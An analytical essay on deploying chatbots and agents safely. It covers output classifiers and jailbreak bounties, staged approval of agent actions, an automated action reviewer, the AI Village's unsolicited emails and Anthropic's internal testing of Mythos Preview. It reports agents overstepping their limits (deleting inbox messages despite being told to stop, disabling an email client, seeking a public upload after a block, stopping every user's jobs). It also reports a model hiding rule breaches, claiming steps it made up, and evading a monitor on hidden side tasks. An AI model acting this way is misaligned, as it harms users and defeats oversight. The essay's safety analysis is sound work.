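While Microsoft was raising the cap, it also let users choose between a precise and a more creative tone, and said it had loosened some behaviour that had "unnecessarily constrained responses". According to gHacks, the company also added tags that helped the model keep track of who had written what. The tags directly addressed one of the suspected causes, so they may well have mattered most. But Microsoft made so many changes in a few weeks that outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed.

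### Whether Microsoft needed the public to find the fault

Mollman reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft made the milder claim that internal testing wouldn't typically find such long and intricate conversations.

The milder claim is plausible, but it describes a choice about how to test. If staff had chatted the way the public did, with 1% of conversations reaching 50 messages, 300 test conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that long. Staff could also have held long conversations deliberately. They might still have missed the fault, because Microsoft says it took a lot of prompting to bring out, but testers can prompt a chatbot for two hours in a laboratory too.

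The public had already found something similar. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. According to Fortune (2023), a user posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot called Sydney had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". Sydney was Microsoft's code name for its chatbot, and the Bing bot used the name with Roose. Matsakis reports that the customer service representative who replied didn't seem to understand what the complaints were about.

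According to Matsakis, Parakhin at first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some. Scott was partly right, because real users do find faults that staff overlook. But Microsoft could have found this one by reading the forum, without a much larger launch.

### Stopping a reply while the model writes it

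A turn limit ends harmless and harmful conversations alike. An output classifier, a separate model that checks another model's output and can stop it, is meant to block only the harmful ones. But chatbots usually display a reply as they write it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A classifier that waits for the complete reply either delays it for the user or checks it only after the user has read it.

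Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dealt with this. Their classifier gives a new score after every token. The score estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, judging by the part written so far. If *s*ₜ is the score after token *t* and *θ* is a threshold that the operator sets, the system stops the reply at the first token where:

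*s*ₜ > *θ*

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the score passes through 0.02, 0.10 and 0.35 before it reaches 0.81. The user sees only the text that appeared before the last score. The system can't take back words already on the screen, so the classifier has to predict what a reply will contain.

Sharma and colleagues train the classifier by giving every unfinished portion of an example the label of the complete reply, so the harmless-looking opening of a harmful reply counts as harmful. At first the training treats each token's score separately. It then shifts gradually towards the highest score so far, because in use a single high score is enough to end the reply. Starting with the highest score would make training unstable, since the classifier would learn from only one token in each example.

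The examples come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training generates questions and answers of both kinds, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. When the developers change the rules, they can generate new examples and retrain. A second classifier checks the user's input and can block a request before the model answers.

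To see how much each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that people had used to attack the system. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse harmful requests. The input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

### Strong protection and usable protection

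Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and could earn up to $15,000 for each successful method they reported. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

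One report seemed to show harmful text getting past the classifier, but the classifier had flagged it. A programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. An output classifier works only if the software that delivers the reply stops as soon as text is flagged. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error.

To estimate how much their protection would hinder an attacker, Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a process with many steps. If the process has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This estimate probably overstates the protection, because a patient attacker can retry the steps that failed.

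The early version was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a version that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted content. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Automated attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers.

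The thousands of hours of attacks and the 0.38% figure come from different systems, though people sometimes quote them together. Human attackers tested the version that refused 44% of traffic. The usable version was tested only with automated attacks, although 5,681 of these used techniques left out of its training. The 0.38% is also an average. Wrongful refusals were more noticeable among questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would run into them much more often than most users.

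### A cheaper classifier and a silent run

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to make the system harder to defeat and able to run with much less compute. Their tests had shown that attackers could get harmful answers past a classifier that read replies without the user's prompt, so they replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

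Against their version of the older design, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000, a little under half the rate. This difference is weak evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 weaknesses on average, and 2 or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. The time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. The one method that got every question answered took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such methods found against the older design.

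The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one, which makes the decision. If the cheap classifier costs *a* per exchange, the expensive one costs *b*, and the cheap one passes on a share *q*, the average cost is:

*a* + *qb*

In their system *a* was about a third of *b*, and *q* was about 10%. The average compute was therefore 0.33*b* + 0.10*b* = 0.43*b*, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would take. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

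This left the first check responsible for about 77% of the computation, and the final system replaced it with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations.

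A probe that reacts to single tokens could stop a harmless reply because of one odd value. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average its raw scores over a run of neighbouring tokens during training. In an invented example, 15 of 16 tokens have a raw score of −4 and one has a score of 6. The score of 6 alone would mean a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average is (15 × (−4) + 6)/16, or about −3.4, which means a probability of about 3%.

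The final system uses a probe for the first check, and a probe combined with a separate classifier for the second. It uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older design, so the final system uses about 1/27 as much as the older design.

| | Early 2025 version | Later 2025 version | Final 2026 system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
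| Who attacked it | People, for about 4,720 hours | Automated attacks only | People, for over 1,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Under 5% of attacks succeeded | No method got fully detailed answers to all eight questions |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up by 0.38 points | 0.05% flagged |

The 0.05% comes from running the system in shadow mode on live traffic. At that rate, it would stop about 500 of every million exchanges. The 0.05% is only roughly comparable with the 0.38 points, which came from a different kind of measurement and a version with different rules.

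A silent run suits this question well. Nearly all users are harmless, so the share of traffic that a classifier flags is close to an upper limit on the share it would wrongly refuse. Some flags will be correct, and someone has to read the flagged exchanges to find out how many. Users are also unaffected if the threshold turns out to be far too strict. A silent run would have shown within minutes that the version that refused 44% of traffic was too strict.

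But the silent run can't measure how well the classifier withstands attack, because attackers learn from refusals and change their approach, and nobody gets refused during a silent run. The 1,700 hours of paid attacks provide that evidence, at least for attackers like the ones Anthropic hired. Paid attacks can still miss weaknesses, as they did with an earlier two-stage version. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts working outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

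### A model for selected organisations

To use classifiers, a developer must be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In computer security the two often look alike, because a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the weak points in the same program. The developer can instead restrict who receives the outputs.

In 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview without offering the model for sale, something it had never done before. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, although it hadn't trained the model specifically for security work. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting real flaws, the model scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6.

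Anthropic gave access only to members of a consortium called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before this model, or a similar one, became widely available. The members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion tokens of output if they spent it on nothing else. The organisations Anthropic trusted could therefore use the model to generate a very large amount of text about security flaws.

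A head start like this helps only if defenders use the time well. Anthropic reported that the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws in a month of tests, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. When Anthropic announced the project, 99% of the flaws still had no fix, and the company hadn't reported how many were confirmed. If the total were 5,000, about 50 would have had fixes, and at 50 a month the rest would take more than eight years. The consortium's task was to fix the flaws much faster than that, before a competitor released a similar model without the restriction.

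Because of the restriction, Anthropic could learn from Glasswing members how useful the model was to skilled defenders, but not what a criminal would try first. To learn that without a public release, a company has to hire people to act as attackers, as Anthropic did to test its classifiers.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says Anthropic's caution may have been justified, but that the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt". A company gains attention by announcing that its model is too dangerous to sell, and it loses little by delaying sales while rivals have nothing as capable. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't settle whether the danger was real. The patched flaws in OpenBSD and Linux are better evidence on that question than the announcement.

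### The dispute over learning from public use

The article compares the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 and then released in stages. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that people were still arguing six years later about whether that had been sensible.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, which drew wide criticism in March 2025, OpenAI defended what it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a system, watches how people use it, and improves its safety measures in response. The argument assumes that systems become more capable gradually, so lessons from this year's model will mostly apply to next year's. If capability instead arrives in one sudden leap, there may be no earlier model similar enough to learn from, and the only way to practice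 is to treat today's systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an expectation of a sudden leap, which it no longer held.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the GPT-2 discussions, called this a rewriting of history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so in his view the release was already iterative deployment. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

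He worried more about the burden of proof. He read the statement as meaning that concerns are alarmist, and releases should continue, unless someone has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called that mentality very dangerous when applied to advanced systems. Much of the evidence about a new system comes from its use, so a company that waits for overwhelming evidence may get it only from the harm itself.

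Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected to learning from public use when the risks are serious. He said gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them, and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argued that companies should first test systems properly in isolation.

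Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, objected that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, whereas a new OpenAI system might differ a great deal from the one before. Raising Bing Chat's limit from 5 turns to 6 was a small change that Microsoft could reverse in a day. Replacing the underlying model is a much larger change, and months of experience with the old model may not help much in predicting how the new one will behave. Trager also thought it strange for OpenAI to rely less on theory when it could use theory and testing together.

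The chatbots' record gives OpenAI some support. Testers found behaviour in Bing Chat that Microsoft's staff had missed, and the company responded within days. The harm seems to have been mostly unsettled reporters and embarrassment for Microsoft, and everyone who used the preview had chosen to join it. But the complaint from India shows that a company learns nothing from a release if nobody collects the results.

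Public use would have been a poor way to learn about Mythos Preview. People see an offensive chatbot reply at once, and the company can withdraw the chatbot. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, nobody may notice for months, and the attacker will still know about the flaw after the model is withdrawn. The case for learning from public use is strong only when people will notice a mistake quickly and its effects are small enough to fix.

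Even then, a company can choose to start with tight limits and loosen them later. Microsoft opened Bing Chat without a turn limit and imposed one after newspapers had published transcripts of its conversations. It could have started at 5 turns and still reached 30 by the summer, learning from real users at each step.

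## Agents that may read and propose but not act, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot only produces text for people to read, so if it mistakenly writes "refund order 1182" in a conversation, the customer is puzzled and nothing else happens. If an agent connected to the payment system produces the same words as a tool call (a request that the surrounding software carries out), the money leaves the account. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small mistake early in an agent's run can also lead to a damaging action later.

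An operator can limit a new agent to reading, but reading isn't always harmless. Opening an email marks it as read, so staff who work through the unread messages will skip it. Following a link in an email can confirm a subscription. Requesting a web page also sends information out, because the address can contain a customer's name. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, through which a specially written email could expose private data without the user doing anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that covers requests for web pages but not file reads or text searches.

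The text of a command may also reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, gives the example of a command that runs a project's setup script. The command looks routine, and a filter for dangerous words would find none in it, but it executes whatever code is in the script.

Removing a tool can also have unexpected results. In one of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email client instead. An operator who withholds a mild action should therefore check which more drastic actions the agent can still take.

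### GitHub's ladder

GitHub's guidance for automated workflows sets out four successive steps: report-only, staged, shadow evaluation and direct writes. In shadow evaluation, unlike in shadow mode, the workflow actually makes its changes, but to a target that nobody relies on.

Suppose a retailer that receives 500 customer emails a day wants an agent to sort and answer them. (The retailer and its numbers are invented.)

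| Rung | What the agent may do | What this tests | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report-only | Read the mail and write a daily report that sorts it by topic and urgency | Whether it understands the mail | It misses none of 300 emails that staff independently marked as urgent |
| Staged | Draft replies and propose refunds, which staff carry out or reject | Whether its decisions are good | Staff find no serious error in 600 drafts |
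| Shadow evaluation | Send replies and issue refunds inside a copy of the mailbox and order system | Whether sending and refunding work properly | 5,000 old emails get exactly one reply each, and no refund is wrong |
| Direct writes | Answer real customers, at first only about deliveries and at most 50 times a day | How customers respond | Complaints are no more common than after replies from staff |

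The first three conditions use the 3/*n* rule, which says that if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The miss rate is therefore at most 1% after 300 urgent emails without a miss, the serious error rate is at most 0.5% after 600 drafts without a serious error, and the failure rate in the copy is at most 0.06% after 5,000 runs without a failure. If 2% of the mail is urgent, the retailer gets 10 urgent emails a day and needs a month to collect 300. Staff have to mark the urgent emails before they see the agent's report, or its labels will influence theirs.

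The last condition compares the complaint rates for replies from the agent and from staff. If 4% of customers complain after a reply from staff, the retailer needs about 550 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent's rate is double. At 50 replies a day from each, this takes 11 days. The retailer should also decide beforehand what would move the agent back to a lower rung. One wrong refund might be enough to return all refunds to the staged rung.

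According to GitHub, staged mode is usually enough when the main risk is a poor decision. Shadow evaluation becomes necessary when making the changes can also go wrong, as when two copies of the agent pick up the same email and both answer it. Staff previewing the replies would see two good drafts, perhaps on different screens, and could miss the duplication. If the agents ran on a copy of the mailbox, staff would see that the customer had been sent two replies and possibly two refunds.

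The guidance also warns against treating every later edit as a correction by a person. If the retailer's software automatically adds a signature to each draft, a simple comparison of the agent's text with the sent text will make it look as if staff changed every draft. The log therefore has to record who or what made each edit. GitHub also recommends keeping the shadow target thin and disposable, so that it doesn't become a second system to maintain.

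### Supplying the results of actions that never happened

An agent is harder to run silently than a model that gives a single answer. When a customer reports a broken kettle, for example, the agent might look up the order, create a return label with the courier, receive a label number and email that number to the customer. In a silent phase, the agent can look up the order in the real database because that changes nothing, but the operator has to block it from creating the label. No label number then comes back, so the agent can't write the email it would have written in the live phase.

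The operator could end the run there and record that the agent tried to create a label. This is easy and safe, but it tests the agent only up to its first attempted change. To see what the agent would do next, the operator needs to supply the missing result.

A stand-in for the courier's system can invent a label number. This works well for one step, but the invented result has to agree with everything the agent looks up afterwards. If the agent checks the order and finds no label, it may create another or apologise to the customer for a fault that doesn't exist. Invented results also tend to be too tidy. Real courier systems time out, reject addresses and return incomplete records, and testing an agent only on clean replies doesn't show that it can handle these problems. A capable model may also detect that the results are fake and behave differently.

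Replaying recorded results avoids having to invent them. If a member of staff handled the same complaint last month, the log contains the courier's real answer. But the recording is usable only as long as the agent does what the employee did. If the agent has a 0.9 probability of matching the recorded action at each step, independently, it will match every step of a ten-step case about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and of a twenty-step case about 12% of the time. The cases it completes are mostly simple ones with one obvious solution, so the results will overstate how well the agent performs. Qi and colleagues describe a related limit on training agents from logs alone. Such an agent takes no risks while it learns, but may behave unpredictably in conditions that the logs didn't cover.

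A copy of the real system gives realistic and consistent answers, since a label created in the copy is still there when the agent checks. But the copy contains customers' private data, and it goes out of date. A copy made at midnight still shows an order as waiting after it has left the warehouse at ten o'clock. The retailer can't copy the courier's or the bank's systems, so it has to use whatever test versions those companies offer. Customers in the copy don't write back either, so the agent's second email in a conversation goes untested.

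Some actions don't need these restrictions because the operator can undo them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests ways of approving a coding agent's commands inside software that rolls back any blocked command and gives the agent the reason. Rollback gives very realistic results for changes to files but can't work for a sent email.

A sensible silent run for the retailer would probably combine these methods, using real lookups where reading is harmless, a copy of the retailer's order system, and a simulated courier. The log should mark which results were real, because otherwise an analyst may blame the agent for a mistake that started with an invented label number.

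### Approval and how it wears down

In staged mode, software must prevent the agent from acting until a person approves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The software didn't make the agent wait for her approval.

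*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the features of deployed agents, describes Claude Code as read-only by default and requiring explicit approval before it edits files or runs commands. Users approve almost every request, 93% according to Anthropic's engineering post and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

As with doctors who usually agree with a model, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking. How people handle the prompts over time is more informative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

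The same study found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That may be reasonable for a coding agent whose edits a programmer can reverse. It works badly for the email agent, because the customer already has the email by the time somebody interrupts. The study estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface are irreversible, and it gives an email to a customer as an example.

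Some of this apparent trust may be habit or lack of time. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Problems with users' review of actions played a part in 105 of the 290 reported cases of damaged files. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information.

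The most direct test of attention was an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures probably exaggerate how careless programmers are at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and knew they were in a study. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may also be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, programmers who were three times as careful at work would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

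Fatigue is not the only reason people approve actions they should reject. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of these 7. Another group reviewed only 10 actions a model had selected, including all 7 that went too far, and approved 46% of the 7 despite having fewer prompts.

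A third group wrote rules in advance, such as "never delete anything". These rules could have settled most decisions, but the group chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 and then usually said yes when asked. In this group, 60% of the excessive actions went through. Some of the difference between groups may be due to Yan assigning later recruits only to this one.

Participants may sometimes have wanted the extra action. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, although the task hadn't mentioned one. That doesn't as easily explain why more than a third of those asked agreed to permanently delete an old work timesheet. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests another reason for bad approvals: the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. "Send this attachment to the supplier" looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't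 know that the attachment came from a confidential folder three steps earlier.

This affects the retailer's second condition, because the 0.5% limit assumes that staff notice every serious error. If they notice only 13.6%, as the testers did, the limit rises to 0.5%/0.136, or about 3.7%. The retailer can measure the share staff notice by planting drafts with known errors, telling staff that it does so, and making sure the software never sends them. If staff catch 90 of 100 planted errors, the limit is about 0.56%, and the agent's clean record is useful evidence that it rarely makes serious errors.

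How a system asks for approval also matters. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of requests to take individual actions. People may disagree with plans more often because plans involve matters of taste, but they are evidently reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes another option in Amazon's agent software, called return of control, that lets the person change the details of a proposed action or add information before it happens. For example, an employee who has to fill in the amount of a refund can't approve it without thinking about the amount.

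### Automated review

Anthropic responded to users' careless approvals mainly by taking most of the decisions away from them. In auto mode, a model reviews Claude Code's risky actions before they happen. These are commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. File reads skip the review, and so do edits inside the project folder, because a programmer can inspect and reverse those edits.

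The review has two stages, like the classifiers that Anthropic uses on its chatbot. The first quickly approves or blocks an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same action at length. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see what the agent has read, since a web page or file could contain instructions meant to mislead it. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

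Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed | Data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of blocked harmless actions from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 examples, the true rate of missed excessive actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

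In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. The same problem could arise if a manager told the retailer's agent to "deal with the backlog" and it refunded everyone in the queue. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

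When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports complaints about agents in general looking for another way after an objection. This is useful if the user objected to one particular method, but it feels like overreach if the user objected to the purpose. Anthropic describes a case of its own in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website before the reviewer stopped it.

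Anthropic first described auto mode as an improvement for people who had switched off approval, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. By August 2026 it claimed that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. In a separate pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

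The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those working on riskier systems may be more likely to choose manual approval.

In tests by an outside company, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. The attempts may not be independent, because they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. With only 72 cases, the 3/*n* rule would allow a success rate of up to about 4%. Even without a reviewer, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

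Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pieces of work. It made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still recommended that people check high-stakes changes themselves. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, so Claude Code users who want an agent that only proposes now have to select that option.

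There is good evidence that an automated reviewer does better than a tired person, at least on plainly dangerous commands. It's less clear who should decide when the reviewer objects. In Yan's study, the model flagged all 7 excessive actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all 7, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. The retailer loses money if a refund is wrongly sent, while a wrongly blocked reply is delayed until an employee looks at it. It can let the reviewer block refunds outright and have people decide the cases where a block would leave a customer waiting.

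### Expert opinion on withholding tools

An operator can avoid these problems by never letting the model act. In 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts to rate 27 measures that AI companies could take, in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. One measure, "capability restrictions", limits a released model's risky abilities, such as browsing the web, calling other software or pursuing long tasks by itself. Under the strictest version, a model could answer questions but not act.

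Uuk and colleagues drew up a list of eight priority measures, based on how strongly experts agreed that each measure would work and how often they chose it as one of their ten preferred measures. Outside audits, incident reports and pre-release risk assessments ranked highest. The list also included filtering inputs and outputs, which 51% to 84% of experts agreed would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. Capability restrictions did not make the list, and neither did releasing powerful models in stages, an approach similar to GitHub's ladder.

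The experts may still have thought limits on tools useful. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The survey covered disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination, and a model can contribute to several of these with text alone. Only 76 of the 303 experts whom Uuk and colleagues approached took part, and 7.9% of those worked in industry. They answered when far fewer people used agents, and might rank limits on tools differently after 2026, when laboratories placed holds on their own agents.

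### The AI Village emails

In the AI Village, a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025, agents were allowed to act from the start. Sage gives a group of agents their own computers, a shared chat and an ambitious goal, and lets them work for hours a day. Each agent has a Google account with email, because Sage wants to learn how well agents handle real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event.

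The first warning came in November 2025, when Sage reported that in two weeks the agents had written about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of them containing errors or inventions. The emails did little harm, largely because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, objects that Sage's account dwelt on the mistakes. He thinks the real problem was that agents could write to strangers without a person reviewing the messages.

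On 22 December, Sage set the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. According to a language model's summary of the week in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. The summary carries a warning that it may contain errors. On Christmas Day, one email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and he replied with a furious public post. Willison found in the project's logs that the agent reported sending Pike's email about six minutes after noting that it had found his address. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied to the email he received with the word "Stop".

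On 26 December, Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails and added the rule to their instructions. Later that day, Sage forbade them to comment on or propose changes to other people's projects on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, said the team should probably have changed the instructions when the agents first began emailing organisations.

Willison at first thought that Sage should have switched off the email accounts instead of relying on an instruction. He then concluded that an instruction was necessary anyway, because an agent with unrestricted use of a computer and a browser can contact people in other ways. But the instruction was a weak remedy, since the agents could still write to anyone. Sage could have restricted their computers to approved websites and held outgoing emails until a person released them. The agents could still have organised an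 event or run a shop, but more slowly.

Sage had told the agents that an act of kindness would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. By Christmas Day, one agent alone claimed 157 acts, but the summary identifies only one confirmed positive response. If Sage had applied that test to each batch before permitting the next, the agents would have stopped after the first day or two.

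On that first day, a reviewer would have had about 35 emails to read from the two busiest agents. Each was polite and looked harmless, so a reviewer reading them one at a time might well have approved them all. The plan to write to hundreds of strangers would have been much easier to reject.

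## New models held back inside the laboratories, 2026

The agents in the AI Village had their own email accounts and computers. An agent that works for the staff of an AI laboratory may also be able to edit the company's code, stop its computing jobs and access systems close to the next model in training. Staff usually get a new model well before customers do, and some models are only ever deployed internally. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model called Model 2, which it has no plans to release.

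### Anthropic's 24-hour window

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use each new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could therefore go straight into coding tools with features like auto mode, where no person approves each action. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic later gave only to selected organisations, became so much more capable during training that the company added a step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains the worry that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers didn't intend) might act against Anthropic from inside the company's own systems.

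For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and its other agent tools, and let only a small group of testers use it. Meanwhile, staff who work on alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick sets of tests in parallel. The system card names these:

| Test | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| An automated audit, in which another model invents situations and plays the user | Bad behaviour across many kinds of task |
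| The same audit with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed | Whether its good behaviour depends on recognising a test |
| Tests of abilities useful for evading safeguards | Whether it could misbehave unnoticed |
| Checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance | Whether it hides dangerous abilities |
| Problems to solve without writing out any reasoning | How much it can work out where nobody can read it |
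| A replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents | How it handles the company's actual work |
| A review of its recent behaviour in training | Bad habits it has already picked up |
| Attempts by security specialists to make it steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys | Whether it would cooperate with a serious theft |

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals. It refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. However, the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up, or submitted mathematical proofs that it had identified as wrong.

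The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block. Staff got the model on 24 February 2026.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that, in monitored internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it put internal technical material on a public web page, though the employee it was working for hadn't wanted this. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, it seemed to recognise that it had broken a rule and tried to hide this. Anthropic admits it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

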